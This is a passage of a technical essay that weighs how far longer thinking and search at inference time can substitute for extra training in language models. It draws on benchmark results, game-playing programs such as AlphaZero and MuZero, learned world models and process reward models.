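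The next model, o3, became known for its results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 had scored only modestly on these puzzles, despite its success on AIME. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation. The larger budget roughly halved the number of errors, and *Scaling inference*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that it cost about $3,000 per puzzle.

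DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published more about its training. It trained R1-Zero to reason through reinforcement learning alone, sampling 16 answers to each question. Brown shows in his Stanford slides that the model's accuracy and the length of its answers rose together during training. Longer thinking may have made the model more accurate, but the results fit equally well with training that improved the quality of each step and lengthened the answers as a side effect.

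### Separating the thinking from the training

One way to tell these apart is to run a finished model at several thinking budgets, as OpenAI did for its second chart. Another is to use a model that can answer with or without extended thinking, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers can also make a model stop thinking sooner or later than it otherwise would.

The developers of s1-32B, a small reasoning model from 2025, used that last method. They trained an existing model on just 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. To shorten its thinking, their software inserted the marker that ends the chain of thought, which forced the model to answer. To lengthen it, the software blocked that marker and added the word "Wait", and the model continued and sometimes found its mistake. Accuracy rose as they let the model think longer.

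*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a later version, s1.1-32B, at four lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. On 500 competition problems, one long chain of thought reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens than a vote among shorter ones. This partly answers Forethought's doubt, because thinking used tokens more efficiently than repeated sampling, at least here. Voting could still be 1.6 times faster, since a computer can generate many short solutions at once.

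However, forcing a model to stop early probably exaggerates how much longer thinking helps. A model that has learned to reason over thousands of tokens will do badly when cut off halfway, and a model trained to be brief might do better with the same number of tokens.

Two estimates of how much of the improvement came from training and how much from longer thinking rely on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both assume that Anthropic made it by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has not confirmed. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model fell at its own, much shorter length. He attributes this gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking, with both measured in percentage points.

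| Benchmark | From training | From longer thinking | Share from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split between training and thinking. Part of the disagreement comes from how Ord and Epoch AI classify the gains. Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor. Epoch AI counts the benefit of those extra tokens as training, while Ord counts it as thinking. They also measure the gains in different units, Ord in percentage points and Epoch AI in an equivalent amount of training compute.

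Ord's treatment of the extra tokens seems reasonable, but his percentages depend on the order in which he applies the two changes. He counts the training first, at a short answer length, and then the longer answers. Suppose the older model were instead given thirty times more tokens before any reasoning training. If it gained as little as GPT-4o did from 64 votes, almost the whole improvement would count as training. Ord's 82% is a good measure of what a user loses by switching the thinking off, but it doesn't measure what OpenAI or Anthropic would have gained from longer answers without the training. GPT-4o's four-point gain suggests they would have gained little.

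### How much training is the gain worth?

Testing the second claim requires estimating how much extra training would bring the same improvement. Epoch AI did this in August 2025 for several pairs of models. To compare o1 with GPT-4o, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models to their training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about 9 times what GPT-4o had used. Estimates for other pairs and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10.

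Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training behind that tenfold gain added less than 20% to the training compute. But the gain comes from both the training and the longer thinking. If they contributed equally on a logarithmic scale, as Epoch AI's even split implies, the longer thinking accounts for a factor of about 3, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 10 to 20 times more tokens.

Epoch AI acknowledges that these numbers are shaky because the curve has few data points, outsiders have to guess which model was built on which, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and improvement was hard to see in writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph.

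Ord uses a less generous rate in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, where 1,000 times more thinking replaces 100 times more training. He attributes it to Jones's study of Hex and to Epoch AI. In Jones's study, 15 times more search replaces 10 times more training, so replacing 100 times more training would take only 225 times more search, less than a quarter of Ord's figure. From his rate and his reading of the o1 charts, Ord makes what he calls an educated guess that a 100-fold increase in ordinary training would correspond to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 had roughly 100 times more training than the one before.

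### A small model with time against a large one without

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to Jones's. It tested whether a fixed amount of computation is better used to train a larger model or to let a smaller one work longer on each question. The smaller model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the larger one had about 14 times as many parameters. The test was 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

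The small model could use its extra computation to write a series of revised answers, each based on the previous attempts, or to generate many candidate solutions and choose among them with the help of a process reward model, a learned scorer that rates each step. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune the model for revision because ordinary models of the time were poor at correcting themselves. Even the tuned model changed about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so a vote or a scorer had to pick the final answer from the whole series.

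They then sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the small model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best method for each level. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty could match best-of-N sampling, where a scorer picks one of N independent answers, with as little as a quarter of the computation.

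The comparison with the large model needs a formula for equal computation. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating D tokens takes about 2ND. Let X be the small model's training cost and Y the cost of answering all its questions once. A model M times larger, trained on the same data, costs M times as much on both counts, or M(X + Y). The small model has already used X, so it can spend the remaining M(X + Y) − X on answers. Its computation per question can therefore grow by a factor of

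M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens the model generates over its working life divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14, the three values of R in the experiment give these allowances:

| R | Use of the model | Extra computation per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | light | about 258× |
| 0.79 | moderate | about 63× |
| 22 | heavy | about 16× |

The small model generally did better on the three easiest levels and sometimes on the fourth. The large model tended to do better on the two hardest levels, and its advantage grew with heavier use because the small model then had less compute for each question. On easy questions, the small model stayed ahead even under heavy use. On the hardest level, no method made much progress at any budget.

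In Hex, replacing 14 times more training would take about 22 times more search. For language models, 16 times more computation for thinking was enough on easy mathematics questions, so the exchange was at least as good as in Hex. On the hardest questions, even 258 times more wasn't enough. The main finding is that thinking replaced training only on problems the model could already solve some of the time, which an average of the two results would hide.

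Several features of the design favour the small model. Snell and colleagues enlarged the other model without giving it more data, which is not the best use of extra training compute, and allowed it only one answer per question. They made 2,048 attempts at each problem to sort the problems but did not count that compute, and for this comparison they sorted them using the correct answers. But neither model had the reinforcement learning that made o1 good at long chains of thought, so a modern reasoning model might do much better with the same amount of compute.

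### Score against compute in 2026

In the literature discussed here, nobody has published the same experiment with the frontier models of 2026, but there are now far better measurements of what one model gains from a larger compute budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, Brown argued that single scores leave out too much and that evaluators should publish curves of performance against compute.

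The broadest set of results comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. They let each attempt run for millions of tokens. When the text grew too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaced the older parts. The models could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times.

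The table below compares their results with the older ones by the percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in computation. These gains, in the last column, are calculated from the published figures. The benchmarks new to the table are FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software work), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

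| Test | Model | Increase in compute | Points gained | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | o1 | 100× | 60 | 30 |
| MATH level 5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30× | 28 | 19 |
| FrontierMath | six models | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | six models | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | six models | 78× | 11.9 | 6 |
| ARC-AGI | o3 | 172× | 11.8 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | six models | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1 |
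| HealthBench | six models | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first claim holds for most of these tests but fails for HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual budget. AIME, the test in OpenAI's famous chart, is an unusually favourable case. Results also vary widely between models, by about 11 points either side of the average on FrontierMath and about 10 on Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath results cover only 12 problems.

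McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. A curve drawn this way can never go down. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, but their findings about how best to divide a budget stayed the same.

Newer models gained more from large thinking budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attributed the progress between generations mainly to solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. Savings in tokens were less consistent. The larger gains in newer models support Brown's condition that the underlying model has to be good enough before extra thinking helps. They also mean that any estimate of how much training a given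 amount of thinking can replace will soon be out of date.

AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, measures the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in hours of work for a skilled person. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. At the lower budget, the length had been doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so a budget 20 times larger gave the same gain as about 13 months of progress in the models themselves. That progress came from better training methods as well as more training compute, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra training compute would have given the same gain.

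It also isn't clear that all of this gain comes from thinking harder. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person, even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A model that stops at 2.5 million tokens may therefore not have finished the job. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this objection to Ord. It proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task, and using the term "inference scaling" only when raising that fraction improves performance. Ord replied under the post in February 2026 that he thought the data supported treating the two cases separately. By his rough reading, the length of task a model could manage sometimes grew as the fifth power of the computation at small budgets, but the returns were poor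 at large ones.

Redwood's distinction also affects the comparison with games. AlphaGo Zero chose one move whether it searched for a tenth of a second or five seconds, but an agent with a larger budget often does more work, such as writing and running another thousand lines of code. The exam questions are the closest counterpart to search before a move, because the answer is short and only the thinking gets longer.

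The newest models need less thinking for the same result. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of many tests while using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player must discover, the software around the model mattered more than the spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with a standard set-up in which it kept only its own notes. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $19,000 at a lower effort setting.

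### Why the scores do not convert

Search added 2,130 Elo points in Go, but OpenAI's AIME figures don't yield a single comparable number for what thinking added in mathematics. Scores rose from 9.3% with one sample of GPT-4o to 74.4% with one sample of o1, and then to 93% with 1,000 re-ranked samples of o1.

The steps are 65 and 19 percentage points, so the second looks much smaller. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses another measure in a note on measuring ability. It counts the "nines" of reliability, so that 90% correct scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. On that scale, the steps are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.56. A third option is to use the Elo formula, treating each question as an opponent that the model either beats or loses to, which gives steps of about 580 and 260 points. No single scale gives the true size of the gain, and the right choice depends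 on whether the user cares more about extra correct answers or fewer errors.

The Elo version also assumes that all the questions are equally hard. If half the questions on a test were easy and half were hopelessly hard, a model's score would stay at 50% even as its ability grew a great deal, and a conversion to Elo would show no progress. Real Elo ratings come from games between players and depend on who those players are. Exploitability, the measure in the poker experiments, is how much a program would lose to a perfect opponent, and it reaches zero at optimal play. A poker program can have the highest Elo because it beats every rival it meets, and still lose a lot of money to a perfect opponent.

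A better method is to estimate how much extra training would reach the same score as thinking longer does, rather than measure the size of the gain. The choice of scale then doesn't matter, because two equal percentages are also equal in nines or in Elo. Jones did this in Hex, and Epoch AI and Snell and colleagues did it for language. The table compares their results with the Go and chess estimates, which are less direct because they use the value of training from Hex.

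| Case | Extra computation per move or question | Equivalent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 15× | 10× |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 10,000× | about 18,000× |
| Small chess network | 12,800× | about 11× |
| PaLM 2, easy mathematics | 16× | at least 14× |
| PaLM 2, hardest mathematics | 258× | less than 14× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10–20× | about 3× |

On this evidence, the second claim is unproven for language models. Thinking longer has helped them about as much as 10 times more training, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 times in Brown's examples from games. The difference is partly because the game programs increased their search far more, from a single evaluation to thousands. But if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate held over a 10,000-fold increase in thinking, it would still match only about 50 times more training. The true figure could be several times higher or lower because Epoch AI's estimate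 is so uncertain, and that estimate describes a model from early 2025.

Models have also become better since then at answering without thinking first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 study, tested the model with its chain of thought switched off. The result was consistent with an AISI estimate that it can solve math problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The study's authors had earlier expected models to reach that level only by the end of the decade. As immediate answers improve, thinking longer adds less on ordinary exam questions, much as search would add less to a better Go network.

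For some problems, longer thinking may have no equivalent in training. METR notes that newer models seem to reach scores that an older model could hardly reach at any expense, and Snell and colleagues found the same on their hardest questions. In those cases, no amount of thinking makes up for the missing training. More training can also fail to replace thinking, because a network carries out a fixed number of steps for each token it produces, and a long enough calculation will not fit into an instant answer. A Go network can always name a move, so its strength without search is easy to measure. A language model that has to reply at once to a problem needing hours of work will score close to zero both before and after ten times more training, so dividing one score by the other gives no useful rate.

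## What stands in for the rules of the game when a language model reasons?

AlphaGo Zero and Libratus searched with the exact rules of their games. A language model writing a proof or a business plan has no such rules, which is a common reason to doubt that the gains from search will carry over to language models.

### What a search program gets from the rules

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways DeepMind's AlphaZero used the rules during search: to update the board after each move, to consider only legal moves, and to stop a line of play once the game was over. When a game ended, AlphaZero used the true result instead of its value function's estimate. Programmers write game simulators with similar functions. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*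 (2026) describes a simulator as a handful of functions that return the next state, the legal moves, the player to move and the payoffs at the end.

The table sets these beside three things a language model might write.

| What the search needs | Go | Proof in ordinary prose | Computer program | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | The exact new board | The exact new text, but perhaps a false step | The exact new code; running it shows what it does on one input | The exact new text, but unknown reactions from customers and rivals |
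| Possible moves | At most 361 points, or a pass | Any sentence | Any line the programming language allows | Any sentence |
| End | Both players pass | The argument reaches its conclusion without a gap | The program meets its specification, if it has one | No definite end |
| Result | An exact score | Right or wrong, but often hard to tell | Test results, which can miss faults | Profit or loss years later, and only for the plan the company chose |

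The first row is easy to misread, because knowing the next state exactly doesn't make the reasoning in it correct. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of tree search for language models by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, treats the text so far as the state. Each added step then leads to exactly one next state, so by this definition a language model has a perfect simulator. If a model working on the earlier counting question writes that there are 67 multiples of 15 up to 1,000, the next state is certain, because it is the old text plus that sentence. But there are only 66, so every later line that uses the number will be wrong too.

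A game of Go can also be written as a list of moves, and adding a move to the list is easy. But the game depends on the board position those moves produce, including which stones have been captured. A Go program computes this position from the list without error, and its value function evaluates the position. A language model's text is like the list of moves, but the model has no such procedure for computing what the text has established so far. It has to infer this, and it can get it wrong.

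A business plan is harder to evaluate by reasoning alone than a proof. The consequences of a line in a proof are fixed, so more computation can in principle reveal them. But whether a rival will match a price cut depends on facts that may appear nowhere in the text or in the model's training, and longer thinking will not supply them.

### Counting the continuations

A Go player in the middle of a game has about 250 legal moves, so there are about 4 billion ways to play the next four moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion ways to write the next two tokens. There are roughly 10⁴⁸⁰ ways to play a 200-move game of Go, and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to write a 1,000-token solution.

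These totals exaggerate the difference, because nearly all of the token sequences are gibberish that the model would never write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many choices a model effectively has. Their branching factor is

B = exp(H/N),

where H is the entropy of the model's whole output (a measure of how unpredictable it is) and N is its length in tokens. If B is 2, the output is as unpredictable as a series of coin tosses, one for each token. On science and engineering exam questions, six models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35. For 1,000 tokens this gives between 10⁹⁰ and 10¹³⁰ effective continuations. If a Go policy leaves three serious candidates for each move, a game of 200 moves has 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵. By this measure the two trees are of similar size.

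Listing the candidates is the difficult part. A search that branched at every token would waste most of its computation, so programs usually branch at whole reasoning steps or whole solutions. According to Wei and colleagues, smaller units allow more precise guidance but make the tree larger and require more computation. At the branching factors above, a 50-token step effectively has between 30,000 and 3 million versions, many of which express the same idea in different words. Programs can't try them all, so they sample a few and search among those.

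In Go, every legal move is open to the search, so it can eventually reach a good move that the policy rated poorly. If a language model samples four next steps and none contains the idea the proof needs, searching among those four won't find it. The low branching factor therefore helps on routine questions, where a good step is also a likely one, and much less on open problems, where a good step may be very unlikely. Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor with a common setting that discards the least likely tokens, which would remove some of these unusual steps from the count.

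### Search with a learned model of the game

The strongest reply to the missing-simulator objection is MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built to work without any of the three uses of the rules. Its neural network turns the current board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. From a hidden state and a move, the network computes the next hidden state, and for each state it predicts the best moves and the likely winner. DeepMind trained the network only to make these predictions accurate, so a hidden state doesn't have to describe a real board. MuZero could still look up which moves were legal in the current position, but not in the future positions it searched.

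MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet in Go it kept up with a program that had perfect rules even when both searched for 10 seconds. A program can therefore search well without an exact simulator. But MuZero still needed the real game in training. It learned from a million batches of 2,048 positions, taken from games in which the real rules determined what happened and who won.

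On 57 Atari video games, more search helped much less than in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. That's plausible, but MuZero also played Atari well with almost no search, so there may have been little left to gain. Both explanations remain possible because Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with a perfect simulator only in Go.

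Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on written records of chess and three other games. Given a position and a move as text, the model writes out the new position, the legal moves and the chance of winning after each. A Monte Carlo tree search calls the model at every new position and uses no chess engine. If the model's output is malformed, the search gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it from then on.

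Without search, the model's chess rating was 2,923. It rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move, 3,131 with 500 and 3,209 with 2,000. The model updated the board correctly in practically every position from ordinary chess puzzles, and in 99.6% of random positions unlike any in real games. Even at 99.6%, it would follow a line of ten moves without error about 96% of the time. Search also helped in Connect Four, in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, and in Hex, though in Hex an engine tracked the board because the model hadn't had enough training to do so.

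The total gain in chess was 286 rating points and took 2,000 calls to the model per move. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times as much training added 500 points. At that rate, the chess gain is equivalent to about four times as much training. Draws between strong chess players compress the ratings, so the true equivalent may be larger. The result shows that a language model can search without an engine, but it is not evidence for gains equivalent to several powers of ten more training.

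Schultz and colleagues also trained a version that writes out a small search tree as text, in a single call, before choosing its move. This is closer to what a reasoning model does, and its play improved as the tree grew. Both versions learned from positions that game engines had scored, and the chess engine, Stockfish, searches with exact rules. As with MuZero, the rules were absent during play, but training relied heavily on them. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and leave open how to design good value functions for general conversation.

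### How well do language models simulate other things?

Researchers have since tested language models as simulators of websites, software and text-based games. In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues measured how often models predicted exactly what an environment would return after each action. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples, was right 77% of the time in a simulated household and 57% in a web shop. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 99.9% in the household and 79% in the shop after training on tens of thousands of recorded runs.

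They then had agents complete whole tasks inside the small trained model and replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that had worked in the real environment from the start in the household, and 67% as often in the shop. If every wrong prediction ruined a run, 79% accuracy per step would leave only 31% of five-step runs intact, so many of the errors must have been harmless. Like MuZero's hidden states, these results suggest that a simulator can be useful without being exact, provided it gets the important things right.

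Models also do better when the prompt states the rules. In *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), which used simple grid worlds, accuracy fell noticeably when the models had to infer how movement worked.

The newest test, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It gave 20 models the history of an interaction and one further action, had them predict the result, and compared each prediction with what happened when the action was executed. The 1,632 items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. GPT-6 Astra did best with 49.6%, the runner-up scored 28%, and all 20 models failed the same 631 items. On average, the models were right 43% of the time when the action changed nothing, but 5% of the time when it changed objects beyond those it named. In one game, a model predicted that crafting an item would succeed, although a limit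 set eleven turns earlier made this impossible.

These figures probably understate how well the models would do in a search. Almost all the items in the 5% group are long audits with many values to report, and one wrong value fails the whole item. But GlobeBench tests only one step at a time, so it doesn't measure how errors add up when a simulator runs on its own predictions.

Brown expects the problem to shrink. He told Latent Space that language models develop an implicit model of the world as they grow and that nobody needs to build one separately, though he said he could be wrong. Results on GlobeBench partly support this view. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 25%, and GPT-6 Astra scored twice that five months later. But GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI also released in September, scored no better than GPT-5.5.

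Language models also need more computation than Go programs to work out what a move leads to. A Go program updates the board in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas the general-purpose models in GlobeBench ran at a high reasoning setting to predict a single step. A tree search with 1,600 simulations per move would need 1,600 such predictions, and some of them would be wrong.

Human behaviour is even harder to simulate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, separates physical, digital, social and abstract worlds, and notes that a state described in text rarely has only one correct next state. A customer might respond to the same offer in many reasonable ways. A simulator for a business plan would have to estimate the probabilities of those responses accurately, and a company that launches a product once has only one outcome to check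 those estimates against.

### Writing the simulator, or running the real thing

A language model can also write a simulator instead of acting as one. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and the records of five games played at random. Gemini wrote the rules as a Python program, and the researchers' software tested the program against the records and returned any errors for Gemini to fix. An ordinary tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one.

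This combination beat or matched Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the games so that Gemini could not have seen them. In the five games without hidden information, the combination played about as well as the same search with the true rules. It clearly failed at the card game gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program still predicted fewer than 80% of the steps in new gin rummy games correctly.

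*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that a simulator can pass the accuracy check Lehrach and colleagues used and still be inadequate for play. The check relies on randomly played games, which seldom reach the situations where an unusual rule applies, but a strong opponent may deliberately seek them out.

For software, the model can often run the code instead of using a simulator. An agent that changes a function and runs the tests gets the actual effects of the change, including those on parts of the program it had not accounted for. It can copy the project, try three repairs in separate copies and keep one, much as a Go program explores three moves and plays one. Calculators and computer algebra systems give similar feedback on steps in mathematics, and proof checkers give it on complete formal proofs. In these fields, the missing simulator is a weak objection to Brown's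 argument, at least for steps a machine can execute.

In other tasks, real consequences arrive too slowly or can't be undone. A sales agent can't send a customer five versions of an offer and then take back four. Brown gave Latent Space the example of drug discovery, where finding out whether a drug extends life takes a long time however quickly the model thinks. Even an imperfect simulator may be useful in such cases. *From Word to World* reports that agents did better when they first tried out irreversible actions in the learned model.

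### Why self-play works in two-player games

Go and two-player poker also differ from most reasoning in being zero-sum. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, which makes it safe for a program to learn by playing against itself.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the players use strategies x and y. Suppose that they play many rounds, in which the first player wins ū per round on average, and let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies. Suppose also that neither player could have done better by more than a small amount ε per round with any single fixed strategy. This is the regret that Libratus's training reduces. For the first player it means that

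max u(x, ȳ) − ū ≤ ε,

where the maximum is over all strategies x. The second player loses ū, so for that player

ū − min u(x̄, y) ≤ ε,

where the minimum is over all strategies y. Adding the two removes ū and leaves

max u(x, ȳ) − min u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε.

As regret shrinks, the average strategies approach a pair that neither player can improve on. If the players also take turns in each seat, a player with these strategies can't lose on average to anyone. The term ū cancels only because one player's winnings are the other's losses. (The proof covers methods based on regret, as in poker. AlphaGo Zero trained in a different way, without this guarantee.)

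Outside such games, a program can do well against copies of itself and badly against everyone else. Brown found this with Diplomacy, where players have to cooperate as well as compete. He told Latent Space that he first tried the approach from poker, which failed because a player has to adapt to how the others behave. He compared it to continuing to speak English at a table where everyone else speaks French. Pluribus, however, learned six-player poker through self-play without any such guarantee and still beat professionals. In mathematics, a model that sets problems for another might just set long multiplications. Brown said that "the AlphaGo analogy breaks down" there, then softened this to say that self-play would not be as easy as it was in Go.

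This objection is to a way of training, and it mostly doesn't apply to search when the model is used. A model that thinks longer about a theorem has no opponent and needs to find one argument that works, starting from what it learned in training. The reasoning models that improved on AIME with longer thinking did not depend on self-play either, because reinforcement learning can reward correct answers to problems that people have already solved.

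Search is simpler in one respect when a game is zero-sum. A chess program can assume that its opponent will make the most damaging reply, because any weaker reply only helps the program. Assuming the same of every customer, supplier and employee would make even a good business look not worth running. When a plan involves other people, search needs a realistic model of what they will do, which brings back the problem of the simulator.

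Self-play also matters indirectly for the claim that gains will continue up to very hard open problems. AlphaGo Zero got past the limits of searching with any one network because self-play kept supplying new games with exact results to train on. Language model developers similarly need a steady supply of new problems that are hard enough to teach the model something and whose answers they can check.

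## Why has tree search guided by a value function carried over so poorly?

The chess model that Schultz and colleagues built could search without an engine because it had learned from positions that Stockfish had scored. No comparable engine exists for scoring half-finished arguments, so running AlphaZero's kind of search on a language model requires training a scorer of partial solutions some other way. The two best-known early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, don't use this kind of search.

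### How AlphaZero chooses a branch

At every branch of its tree, AlphaZero follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here s is the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried move a from s, and N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves from s. Q(s, a) is the average of the value estimates from the tries of a, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy gives a. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves the policy gives a higher probability, shrinks each time the search tries the move, and grows slowly as the search tries other moves.

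The rule works for text too. Suppose a small language model is working on the earlier question of how many numbers up to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by 15, and has found 333 multiples of 3, 200 of 5 and 66 of 15. Step A adds 333 and 200 and subtracts 66 once, which leads to 467 unless the model later corrects the mistake. Step B subtracts 66 from both 333 and 200 before adding, which leads to the right answer, 401. Finishing on its own, the model reaches 401 in 30% of attempts after step A and 60% after step B, and its policy gives each step a probability of 0.5. The value function correctly gives B a value of 0.6, but it gives A and everything that follows from A a value of 0.9, because step A is the correct method for a more common question.

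With c = 1 and one try of each step, A's total is 1.25 and B's is 0.95. The search tries A three more times before B's bonus is large enough for B to get a second try. A gets about 87 of the first 100 tries and about 950 of the first 1,000, so more search puts a larger share of the tries on the wrong step. If A had its correct value of 0.3, B would get those shares instead.

A Go program usually recovers from such an error. Its later tries reach positions where White has captured the stones, the estimates there are lower, and the average for the bad move falls. If a line reaches the end of the game, the exact score replaces the estimate. In the counting question, the faulty subtraction stays in the text, and a scorer that missed it once may well miss it in every continuation. Reaching the end doesn't help either, because the program doesn't have the correct answer, 401, to check against and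 has to use the same scorer to evaluate 467.

### Why game programs learn good values

AlphaZero started from random play and learned its move probabilities and value estimates entirely from games against itself (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In chess, it played about 44 million games in roughly nine hours. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) cites that number of games as an example of how much data the method needs.

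Each of those games ended in an exact result, which served as a label for every position in it. Producing the labels took no computation beyond playing the games, and they covered the kinds of position the program reached in its own play. Further games also tended to correct the network's errors. If the network overrated some attack, the program would choose it, lose, and produce new labels that lowered the estimate.

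### Labels for half-finished solutions

A process reward model is meant to do the same job for reasoning. It takes a question and the first few steps of a solution, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its developers need labels for partial solutions and have found two main ways to get them.

One way to train a scorer for intermediate steps is to pay people to judge them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and his colleagues at OpenAI had annotators judge each step of model-written solutions to competition problems. The scorer trained on these judgements chose correct solutions more often than one trained only on final answers. But hard problems require expert annotators, which makes the approach slow and expensive to scale, as Xiang, Snell and colleagues point out in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025).

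The other way, which a method called Math-Shepherd introduced, needs only questions with known answers. The software cuts a solution off after some step, has a language model finish it K times, and uses

value = (completions that reach the known answer) / K

as the label for that step. A network then learns to predict these labels, so that a search can get an estimate without paying for K completions each time.

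This is close to what AlphaZero does, but the labels are much noisier and cost far more. Xiang and colleagues trained such a scorer with K = 16. For a step with a true value of 50%, sixteen completions give an estimate with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. If one step has a true value of 50% and another 60%, the labels will rank them in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. More completions reduce the noise but cost more. Building a search tree for a single mathematics problem with 128 completions per partial solution took Xiang and colleagues up to 20 million tokens, about $100 and up to half an hour.

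The labels also measure whether the model can reach the right answer from a given step, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a high value if the model tends to correct it later, and a correct but difficult step gets a low value if the model can't continue from it. This is arguably the right quantity for search, but it changes whenever the model does. It's also available only for questions whose answers can be checked automatically, which excludes most proofs and scientific derivations.

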